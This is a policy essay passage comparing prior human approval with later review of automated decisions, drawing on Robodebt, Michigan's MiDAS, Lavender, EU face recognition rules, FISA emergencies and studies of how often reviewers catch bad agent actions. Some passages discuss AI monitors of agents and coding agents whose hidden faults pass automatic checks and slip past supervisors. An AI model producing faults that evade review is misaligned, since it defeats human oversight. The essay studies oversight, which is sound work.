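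In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. The magazines also reported that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. If those figures are right, as many as 3,700 people were marked by mistake, and checking each target's sex would have caught only the mistakes involving women.

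The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 it acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces still followed the law. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target and what they looked at. The army could keep such records, as Utah does for warrants.

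### What helps reviewers catch more

Claude Code sometimes shows the user a plan for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Plans are written in ordinary language, appear less often and concern something the user cares about. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch wrongful acts, because they may reject a safe plan when they want the work done differently.

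*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which a person makes one decision about a plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. An agency could do something similar by asking a senior official to approve a new rule for stopping benefits, with examples of who would lose money, before the software applies it to 5,000 people. Like any standing authorisation, this would help the official catch a bad rule but not a wrong fact about one recipient. Software would also have to check that each later act stayed within the plan.

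There is only weak evidence that reducing the number of requests counters fatigue. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the safe actions and passed the other 10 actions, including all seven bad ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, slightly fewer than the people who had to decide on all 18 actions. A third group wrote their own standing rules first, saw about 11 prompts on average and did worse still. However, sessions took only about 11 minutes on average, so participants had little time to get tired, and fewer requests may well help in an eight-hour shift. Findings on time pressure are also mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns doctors who examine tissue samples, the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

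Giving the reviewer better evidence has more support. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, and several steps later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is the right recipient and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains every row of the invoices. The user can't tell this from a prompt that shows only the last step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents, links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effects.

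Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
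| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more. The analysis was not preregistered. With the better prompts, reviewers took about twice as long as with the short description, so an agency would need about twice as many of them. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

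The facts on the screen came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's own account of its actions. A bank could likewise show the reviewer the customer's transactions and the rule that triggered the freeze, instead of a summary by the program that proposed the freeze. The reviewer would still miss anything the recorder failed to capture.

Having to give reasons also makes people more selective. In a randomised experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students who had written a short proposal received eight suggestions from an AI model, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to choose which suggestions to use accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41%, and they accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the first group. Many of the justifications were superficial,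 so the pause may have helped as much as the reasoning. Writing eight justifications is fairly easy, but a reviewer with 80 cases a day would soon start pasting in a stock phrase.

A judge in Utah who refuses an application has to explain why, while one who approves it can send back a mostly completed form. The median refusal took nearly seven minutes and the median approval under three. Refusing may take longer partly because doubtful cases need more thought, but the extra work also gives a busy judge an incentive to approve. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An agency can remove this imbalance by requiring a short reason for approvals as well as refusals.

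*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the software, and having them record their own judgment before they see its recommendation. Someone reviewing a freeze would look at the transactions and write down "freeze" or "don't freeze" before the risk score appeared. This prevents the score from influencing the first answer, though the reviewer still knows that the software flagged the case. Mixing in accounts that the software had not flagged would solve this but create more work.

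In the experiments by Yan, Hossain and Tao, between a third and a half of the requests were bad, so participants had many chances to notice that something was wrong. An approver who meets one bad request in a thousand may stop looking. Planted test cases could help by making bad requests more common and showing how many the approver catches. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage for this purpose.

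An agency could add 100 wrongful freezes to its reviewers' queue over a few months, using software that prevents them from taking effect. If reviewers stopped 14, their true catch rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to show that approval isn't working. Reviewers would also learn of their mistakes soon afterwards, whereas judges in Utah probably never hear whether the searches they approved found anything. The planted cases have to be as hard to catch as real ones, because easier cases would make the measured catch rate too high.

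Few organisations seem to have published such tests of their own approvers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that AI monitors now do most of the reviewing of agents' research work at AI companies, and people check what the monitors pass on. Nobody has published a comparable test of how many problems those people catch. The paper recommends measuring the whole review chain, including problems that no monitor reports.

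Mistakes that leave no visible sign are the hardest to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work. They readily noticed when the program visibly failed, but when the fault was hidden and the automatic checks passed, they often missed it and remained confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

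A wrongful freeze is usually a hidden fault of this kind. The screen shows no error, so a reviewer who reads every transaction and writes a sensible reason may still approve the freeze.

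## Can later review undo the harm?

A customer whose account is wrongly frozen has to rely on after-the-fact review, whether or not someone approved the freeze. The Supreme Court let officials stop Eldridge's disability payments before a hearing partly because he would get all the money back if he won. Australia and Michigan have since run automated benefit schemes that took people's money on bad evidence and left them to contest it later. Both governments eventually paid it back, but by then some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and some had died.

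### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually cover longer periods. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to spread a person's recorded income evenly over the period and compare the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, even though she correctly reported earning nothing in those months.

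The department asked people to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't send enough information, it treated the difference as a debt. It then took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, or sent debt collectors. Eldridge also got a letter and a chance to reply, but the department's letters made people disprove debts for which it had no real evidence. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Someone might therefore need payslips from a casual job five years earlier.

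Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of A$1,970 each. There is no error rate in the usual sense, because every debt that relied only on averaging was legally invalid, yet some of these people did owe something when the department recalculated their debts from better records.

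Later review worked fairly well for the few people who reached it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports figures from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the Robodebt scheme. In 431 cases going back to 2016, the appeals tribunal did not accept that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, while in 114 others it accepted averaging. (A minister's answers in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* give 424 instead of 431.) In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the method was unlawful. The tribunal's first-level decisions were private. An appeal would have made the reasoning public, but the department didn't appeal. People who won got relief from their own debts, but the department kept using the same method against everyone else.

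A tribunal source expected Robodebt cases to take at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The department claimed debts from about 8,000 people a month on average, so between 50,000 and 65,000 people could receive a debt claim before the tribunal heard the first Robodebt case.

The scheme had prior approval. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal left out the warning and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Having a caseworker approve each debt might not have helped much either, since a caseworker who had been told that averaging was lawful would have approved nearly all of them. The best chance to prevent the harm was an independent legal check of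 the rule before the first letter went out.

### What Australia repaid

By June 2021 the government had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected. It could do this without waiting for people to complain, because its own records showed whom it had taken money from. The class action, by then largely about interest, settled that month for a further A$112 million.

The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The lawyers reopened the settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation and up to A$60 million for administration. The first settlement had been too low partly because the government held the evidence. Anyone who sues over a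 secret algorithm is likely to face the same problem.

Under the robodebt settlement, people who had paid an invalid debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them another loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which covers further financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

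Unlike the refunds, this money goes only to people who asked for it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who neither registered nor opted out would get nothing and lose the right to sue. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people registered. That is at most 29% of those with a Robodebt. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

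Garbutt-Young puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This seems to include about A$1 billion in uncollected debts that the government cancelled, so actual payments are closer to A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

Some of the harm is permanent. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick each lost a son to suicide after he received a Robodebt notice. Under the new settlement, people close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if they can prove the debt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote of the suffering as a whole that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

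After-the-fact review is also supposed to hold officials to account and prevent a repeat. More than six years after Robodebt ended, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on six people referred to it over the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, publication of important tribunal rulings and, where the law allows, a halt to debt recovery while someone is disputing the debt. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026 an independent member of parliament was still calling for a law on automated decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

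Agencies may also still be failing to act on tribunal rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that most of the four agencies it examined had no agency-wide system for improving their decisions after losing at the tribunal. It also mentions that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law rather than a tribunal ruling from that August. The department may have had a good legal argument, but a court should decide whether its reading was correct.

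### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* describes how the software searched people's records for discrepancies. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made, but on a smaller scale. It then sent the person a questionnaire, and if no answer came within about ten days, it could determine that the person had committed fraud.

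A mismatch between two records can't establish fraud, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. A person's failure to reply can't establish it either, especially when the agency has sent its questions to an online account that the person no longer uses. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and added a penalty of up to four times the amount. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

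The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two of the people accused. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It cleared him on 30 September 2015, almost ten months after the accusation and three weeks after he filed a class action. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency first rejected his appeal as late, then cleared him too. Both men got back everything the agency had taken.

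Reports differ on how many people MiDAS wrongly accused. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives about 40,000 and an error rate of 93%. The 93% comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases. In January 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported the results for all the cases. The computer alone had made 40,195 fraud findings, of which about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates isn't a clean measure of how much the staff helped.

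The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a formal agreement to keep its reforms. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, the state admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

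Compensation took much longer. Michigan argued that people could not sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state supreme court did not reject that argument until July 2022, by four votes to three. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge approved it in January 2024.

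Most of the people accused got no share of the settlement. Claimants had to sue within six months of first losing property, and Bauserman filed on 9 September 2015, so the settlement covered only losses from 9 March 2015 onward. A third claimant, who had sued with Bauserman and Broe, had already lost his claim under this rule. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names, while Carr gives about 3,000 plaintiffs. If 8,100 people had shared the settlement equally, each would have received about $2,470 before legal fees.

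Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who still failed credit checks years later. Many of those affected used their refunds to pay the lawyers who had helped them appeal. These harms are harder to reverse than an absurd trade, which an exchange can cancel the same day, before most people have relied on it. A family that lost its house in 2014 has moved and perhaps changed schools and jobs, and someone else owns the house.

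### When the reviewers agree with the mistake

For years, Dutch courts sided with the tax authority when it demanded back whole years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made small errors such as leaving out a signature. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff still handled the selected cases, so the demands were not purely automated.

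Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court for benefits cases upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing demands that parents repay childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority, the government and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each, and officials were still processing claims years later.

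Courts had also placed about 2,000 children from affected families outside the home. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no clear sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely, and nobody knows how many it caused. If it did cause some, compensation can't return the years those parents and children spent apart.

### Few appeals and many reversals

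The Australian tribunal made 545 decisions on averaging, about one for every 800 people with a Robodebt. People won 79% of them. This ratio may understate how many people contested a debt, because some may have persuaded the department to drop it without going to the tribunal. In Michigan, Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, and that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time.

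American health insurance has a similar pattern, although software doesn't make all of the decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare plans fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged. The plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

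Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users reasons for removing a post or restricting an account, and a free way to complain. The European Commission has counted about 165 million complaints since 2024, of which about 30% succeeded. Platforms log billions of decisions every six months, so users probably challenge a few per cent of them at most. Many of the decisions concern adverts and shop listings that few people would bother to defend. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, and these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. A successful appeal may still come too late, for example when a post about an election is restored after the vote.

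A high reversal rate shows that appeals work for the people who make them, but it also suggests that many people who don't appeal have good cases. For example, an agency might stop benefits for 10,000 people, of whom 200 appeal and 160 win. If the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong at the same rate, 80%, then 7,840 mistakes would remain and the appeals would have corrected only 2% of the total. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other decisions is probably lower. But even if only 8% of them were wrong, 784 mistakes would remain and the appeals would have corrected about 17% of the total.

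Michigan is unusual because the agency later checked everyone. Appeals had suggested an error rate of 92%, and the full review put it at 85% for findings the computer had made alone. The people who appealed therefore had only slightly better cases than the rest. This won't be true everywhere, but an agency that loses most of its appeals should assume it may be true, stop collecting, and check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

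The agency also has to count the cases it settles. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to senior managers along with the share of decisions that the tribunal overturns. Otherwise an agency could settle every strong appeal and keep a low reversal rate while the rule behind those decisions continues to harm people.

### Shavell's comparison

Economists have studied a similar choice between preventing harm and paying for it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care, even if no regulator tells it how. Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulation.

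He first asked who knows more about the risk. If the company knows better than the regulator what precautions cost and how much they help, liability lets it choose sensibly, whereas a regulator may demand too much or too little. With account freezes, the customer may know most, as with the woman who sold her car, and this favours later review. Robodebt was different because the decisive question was legal, and the government's own lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began.

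Liability also works less well when the wrongdoer can't pay. A company with only $1 million has little more financial reason to prevent a $50 million accident than a $1 million one. Governments and large banks can usually pay, although legal limits such as Michigan's six-month deadline may mean they don't have to. A small security company whose software disables a hospital may be unable to pay. In that case, prior approval or compulsory insurance is more useful than a right to sue.

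Shavell's third factor is the chance that nobody will sue, because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to its cause. On this factor, liability is poorly suited to automated benefit decisions. A single Robodebt was usually smaller than the legal fee for fighting it, and many people believed they must have owed the money. Class actions help, but somebody has to organise and fund them.

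Finally, later review can cost less to run, because courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone, including the great majority who would have done no harm. This advantage is real when errors are rare but can disappear when they are common. Australia set aside up to A$60 million to distribute the new settlement, or about A$480 for each person who registered. Half an hour of prior checking for each of the 433,000 people, at an assumed A$100 an hour, would have cost about A$22 million.

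Shavell thought that the first and last factors usually favour liability, that the other two favour regulation, and that a mixture is often best. His argument assumes that wrongdoers care about having to pay for the harm. That is reasonable for a company, but the officials behind Robodebt were spending taxpayers' money, and most of the payments fell due after the scheme had ended. The threat of later review therefore deters public agencies less than the firms Shavell had in mind.

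### A test for prior approval

These considerations fit into a rough calculation for a single kind of act. Let *p* be the chance that the act is wrongful, *d* the chance that the approver catches a wrongful act, and *h* the harm that a wrongful act does. Approval then prevents an average harm of *p·d·h* per act, but later review would have repaired some of that harm anyway. If *q* is the chance that a wrongful act gets a later review, and *r* is the share of the harm that the review repairs, the benefit of approval over later review alone is *p·d·h·*(1 − *q·r*).

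Approval costs *k* for every review. It also delays rightful acts, which make up a share 1 − *p* of the total, and each delay costs *c*. Assume for now that the approver never blocks a rightful act. Prior approval then pays when:

*p·d·h·(1 − q·r) > k + (1 − p)·c*

In a hypothetical system that freezes accounts, one freeze in 20 is wrongful and does $2,000 of harm. Half of the wrongful freezes are later reviewed, which repairs 80% of their harm, so on average 60% of the harm from a wrongful freeze remains. If an approver checks every freeze beforehand, at $5 each, and catches half of the wrongful ones, the average gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 × 0.6, or $30 a freeze. If delaying a rightful freeze costs $10, because a little stolen money leaves the account, approval is worth having, since its total cost is $5 + 0.95 × $10, or $14.50 a freeze.

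The other rows change one or two of these numbers. The catch rate of 13.6% is the one that Anthropic's coding testers achieved.

| Catch rate | Cost of delay | Chance of later review | Gain per act | Cost per act | Does approval pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $10 | 50% | $30.00 | $14.50 | Yes |
| 50% | $100 | 50% | $30.00 | $100.00 | No |
| 13.6% | $10 | 50% | $8.16 | $14.50 | No |
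| 50% | $10 | 5% | $48.00 | $14.50 | Yes |
| 13.6% | $10 | 5% | $13.06 | $14.50 | No |

If delay costs $10, approvers have to catch about 24% of wrongful freezes to be worth employing. If they catch 50%, approval is no longer worth its cost once delay costs more than about $26. In the last row, careless approval isn't worth its cost even though later review reaches hardly anyone, which is a little surprising. The bank in that row should spend the money on finding its mistakes afterwards, or on better approvers.

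The assumption that approvers never block a rightful act is generous. Suppose they wrongly block one rightful freeze in 100, and each time a thief gets away with $2,000. This raises the average cost by $19 to $33.50, and approval no longer saves money even in the first row. An automatic pre-check costs so little and runs so fast that it can be worthwhile even with a very low catch rate, but it too must block few rightful acts.

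The test also treats each mistake as separate. In Michigan 85% of the computer's own findings were wrong, and at that rate even approvers who caught only 13.6% of the mistakes would easily pay for themselves in this example. But the agency would have done far better to check a few dozen cases, discover how bad the software was and switch it off. An agency needs a rough estimate of *p* before it can use the test, and a small trial would provide one.

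When force is lethal, later review repairs nothing for the person who died, so *r* is zero, and *h* is very large. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they write safety rules. Suppose one strike in 20 wrongfully kills one person, a harm of $10 million, and reviewing a strike beforehand takes analysts several hours and costs $1,000. Even approvers who catch only 13.6% of wrongful strikes would prevent an average of $68,000 of harm per strike, and better approvers would prevent much more. Requiring approval is therefore worthwhile unless delaying a rightful strike costs more than about $70,000. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, delay may cost very little.

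The opposite is true for an incoming missile. Suppose a ship has a crew of 300, and waiting for approval adds a one in ten chance that the missile kills them all. The delay then causes an average of 30 deaths, valued at $300 million. At the same error rate, a perfect approver would prevent only $500,000 of harm per shot, so the crew should let the gun fire without approval. They can still reduce *p* beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft away.

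## Do exceptions swallow the approval rule?

A warship's crew can justify letting its gun fire without approval while missiles may be incoming, but not once the ship is back in harbour. According to the second half of the paralysis-or-exemption dilemma, exceptions like this one grow until most acts go unapproved. That could happen because the law exempts emergencies, because officials call too many cases urgent, or because users find approval tiresome and switch it off. The evidence is strongest for users switching it off, which also seems to have widened the exceptions most.

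### Live face recognition in Europe

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The EU's AI Act bans the police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in serious crimes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each country must pass a law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Two trained people must also separately confirm a match before the police act on it, so the software doesn't coerce anyone by itself.

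Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. The urgent procedure is a form of later confirmation, like the 48-hour rule for arrests. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, in the Act's preamble, limits urgent starts to cases where asking first is "effectively and objectively impossible", and requires the police to explain why they didn't ask sooner.

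Each approval covers a whole operation, not each face scanned. If a station camera scans 5,000 people an hour, the police could scan 120,000 in the 24 hours before their request for approval is due. The rule, reprinted in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets a deadline for the request but none for the decision. Unless national law adds one, the cameras can keep running while the authority decides.

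Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), a draft decree that the Italian government sent to parliament in June, gave the prosecutor 24 hours after the request to decide. The police could therefore run the system for at most 48 hours without approval. If no approval came, they had to stop and delete the data, and nobody could use the results.

The Italian draft defined urgency more loosely than the European preamble, though. Under the draft, a case was urgent if there was good reason to think that delay could cause serious and irreparable harm. Suppose the police learn on Monday that a man plans to attack a football match on Saturday, and they do nothing about cameras until Saturday afternoon. The case passes the Italian test because waiting for approval could then be disastrous, but it fails the European one because the police had five days to ask.

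The police also had to notify the prosecutor before an urgent start, but they could do this orally. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, objects to letting them begin on such a simple notice, without a judge. Another problem is that police who have time to telephone a prosecutor often have time to ask for a decision on the same call. A prosecutor who hasn't seen the evidence might be unable to approve a complicated operation in five minutes, but could at least stop an obviously bad one.

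The government approved a revised decree on 4 August. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) reports that a prosecutor approves preventive use for renewable periods of up to fifteen days, while a judge decides on use in criminal investigations. Some members of the governing coalition had wanted a judge for preventive use too. In il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the deputy justice minister says that the division between prosecutors and judges depends partly on urgency. The decree took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) reports that live use began the next day.

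Swedish police planned to start using real-time facial recognition in the south of the country in autumn 2026, mainly in the hope of catching contract killers. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reports that the Swedish Bar Association had opposed the plan to have prosecutors approve its use. The association also objected that the plan didn't include a public representative, a lawyer who speaks for the privacy of people who can't take part in the decision. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which may satisfy the AI Act, but a prosecutor who works with the police is less detached than the magistrate Justice Jackson had in mind. An approval rule can therefore become weaker without more exceptions if the person giving approval is less independent of the police.

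The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, the amendments ban two more practices from 2 December, and noze reports that the amendments postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Neither change loosens the approval rule for face recognition. No EU country appears to have published how often its police start using face recognition before approval in urgent cases, so it is too early to tell whether they are using the exception more often.

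### Emergency surveillance in the United States

FISA, the American law on foreign intelligence surveillance, has had an emergency exception since 1978. The Attorney General can approve urgent surveillance of a particular target without a court order, but has to tell a judge at the time and apply for an order soon afterwards.

Congress has lengthened the time the government has to apply after an emergency approval. When Congress extended FISA to physical searches in 1994, it set the limit at 24 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006*. The limit for electronic surveillance was also 24 hours until Congress raised it to 72 after the September 2001 attacks, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, § 1806* (2017). In 2008 Congress raised the limit to seven days. These applications take a lot of work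 to prepare, which is an innocent reason for a longer limit. But a longer limit also makes the emergency procedure more convenient, and the government can now run surveillance for seven times as long as under the 24-hour limit before it has to apply.

Officials used the exception much more after 2001. AP reported in 2003 that Attorney General John Ashcroft had approved more than 170 emergency requests since the September 11 attacks, triple the number in the previous 23 years. The yearly rate rose roughly 45-fold, from two or three to about 113. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations* reported that officials had "seized on" the provision and that the court almost always approved these requests afterwards.

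Even so, emergencies probably made up only about a tenth of the more than 1,000 applications the government made in 2002, so the exception didn't swallow the rule. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the longer deadline, because the attacks created more real emergencies at almost the same time.

Figures for later years would show whether the share kept rising. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 1807* requires reports on how many times the government used emergency surveillance and how often the court approved or refused it afterwards. These reports go to committees of Congress, and the public totals don't count emergencies separately. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) gives 2,371 applications in 2007 and 1,745 in 2011, then a rise of about 5% in 2012, when the court refused no request for electronic surveillance. These totals could be the same even if emergencies had grown from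 a tenth of applications to half.

Section 702 may have weakened the requirement for individual orders more than the emergency exception did, because it replaced those orders with yearly approval for many foreign targets abroad. Looking only at the emergency exception would not reveal this change. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reports that individual applications fell in later years while Section 702 targets rose to 232,432 in 2021. That number overstates how much surveillance moved from individual orders to yearly approval, since many of those people might never have needed an individual order under the old law.

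### Urgent police searches

American police can also enter a home or search someone without a warrant in an emergency, such as when they are chasing a suspect or someone inside needs help. They don't have to ask a magistrate to confirm the search afterwards. A judge usually considers it only if a defendant asks the court to exclude the evidence, so there is no regular count of urgent searches. Warrants are few compared with searches, but that doesn't show how many searches were urgent, because many searches without a warrant rely on consent or follow an arrest.

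Court cases show how officials can stretch the idea of urgency. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a driver refused a breath test, and an officer had his blood taken at a hospital without trying to get a warrant. Missouri argued that every such case was an emergency because alcohol is always leaving the blood. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because police in many places can now get a warrant by telephone or computer. Blood alcohol falls by about 0.02 percentage points an hour, so waiting half an hour would lower the reading by about 0.01, against a usual legal limit of 0.08. In Utah, judges approve half of these warrant applications in under two minutes, so police there have even less reason to skip them. Faster approval can thus narrow an emergency exception without changing its wording. But in 2019 the Court largely exempted blood tests of unconscious drivers from the warrant requirement.

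Officials can also cause the emergency themselves. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police lost sight of a drug suspect they were following, smelled marijuana at an apartment door and banged on it. They heard movement, thought someone was destroying evidence and broke into what turned out to be the wrong apartment. The Supreme Court held that police may rely on an emergency that follows their knock, as long as they didn't create it by violating or threatening to violate the Fourth Amendment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought this would let the police routinely avoid warrants in drug cases.

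An organisation that runs software can create urgency without meaning to. If a bank checks for fraud only in the last second before a payment leaves, every suspicious payment is urgent. If the bank instead ran the check when the customer set up the payment the day before, an employee might have time to call the customer.

These rules leave very different amounts of time before anyone independent has to look at the act:

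| Urgent act | When independent review happens | If the reviewer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest without a warrant in the US | A judge decides, normally within 48 hours | The police must release the suspect |
| Live face recognition under the AI Act | Police must ask within 24 hours; no deadline for the decision | Police stop and delete the data |
| The same under Italy's June draft | Police must ask within 24 hours; prosecutor decides within 24 more | Police stop and delete the data, and nobody can use the results |
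| Emergency surveillance under FISA | The government must apply within seven days | It must stop and generally can't use the information as evidence |
| Urgent police search in the US | Only if someone challenges it | A judge may exclude the evidence |

### Users who switch approval off

People can also waive approval when there is no emergency. According to data Anthropic published in August 2026, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips all permission prompts. About 62% of users had used this mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which let it run programs and change files.

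The 62% figure includes anyone who did this even once, perhaps for a harmless command, so it is a poor measure of how many commands went unapproved. The 25% figure is more useful, but it counts sessions, and people may skip the prompts mainly when they have a long task. If those sessions averaged three times as many commands as the others, half of all commands would have run in them.

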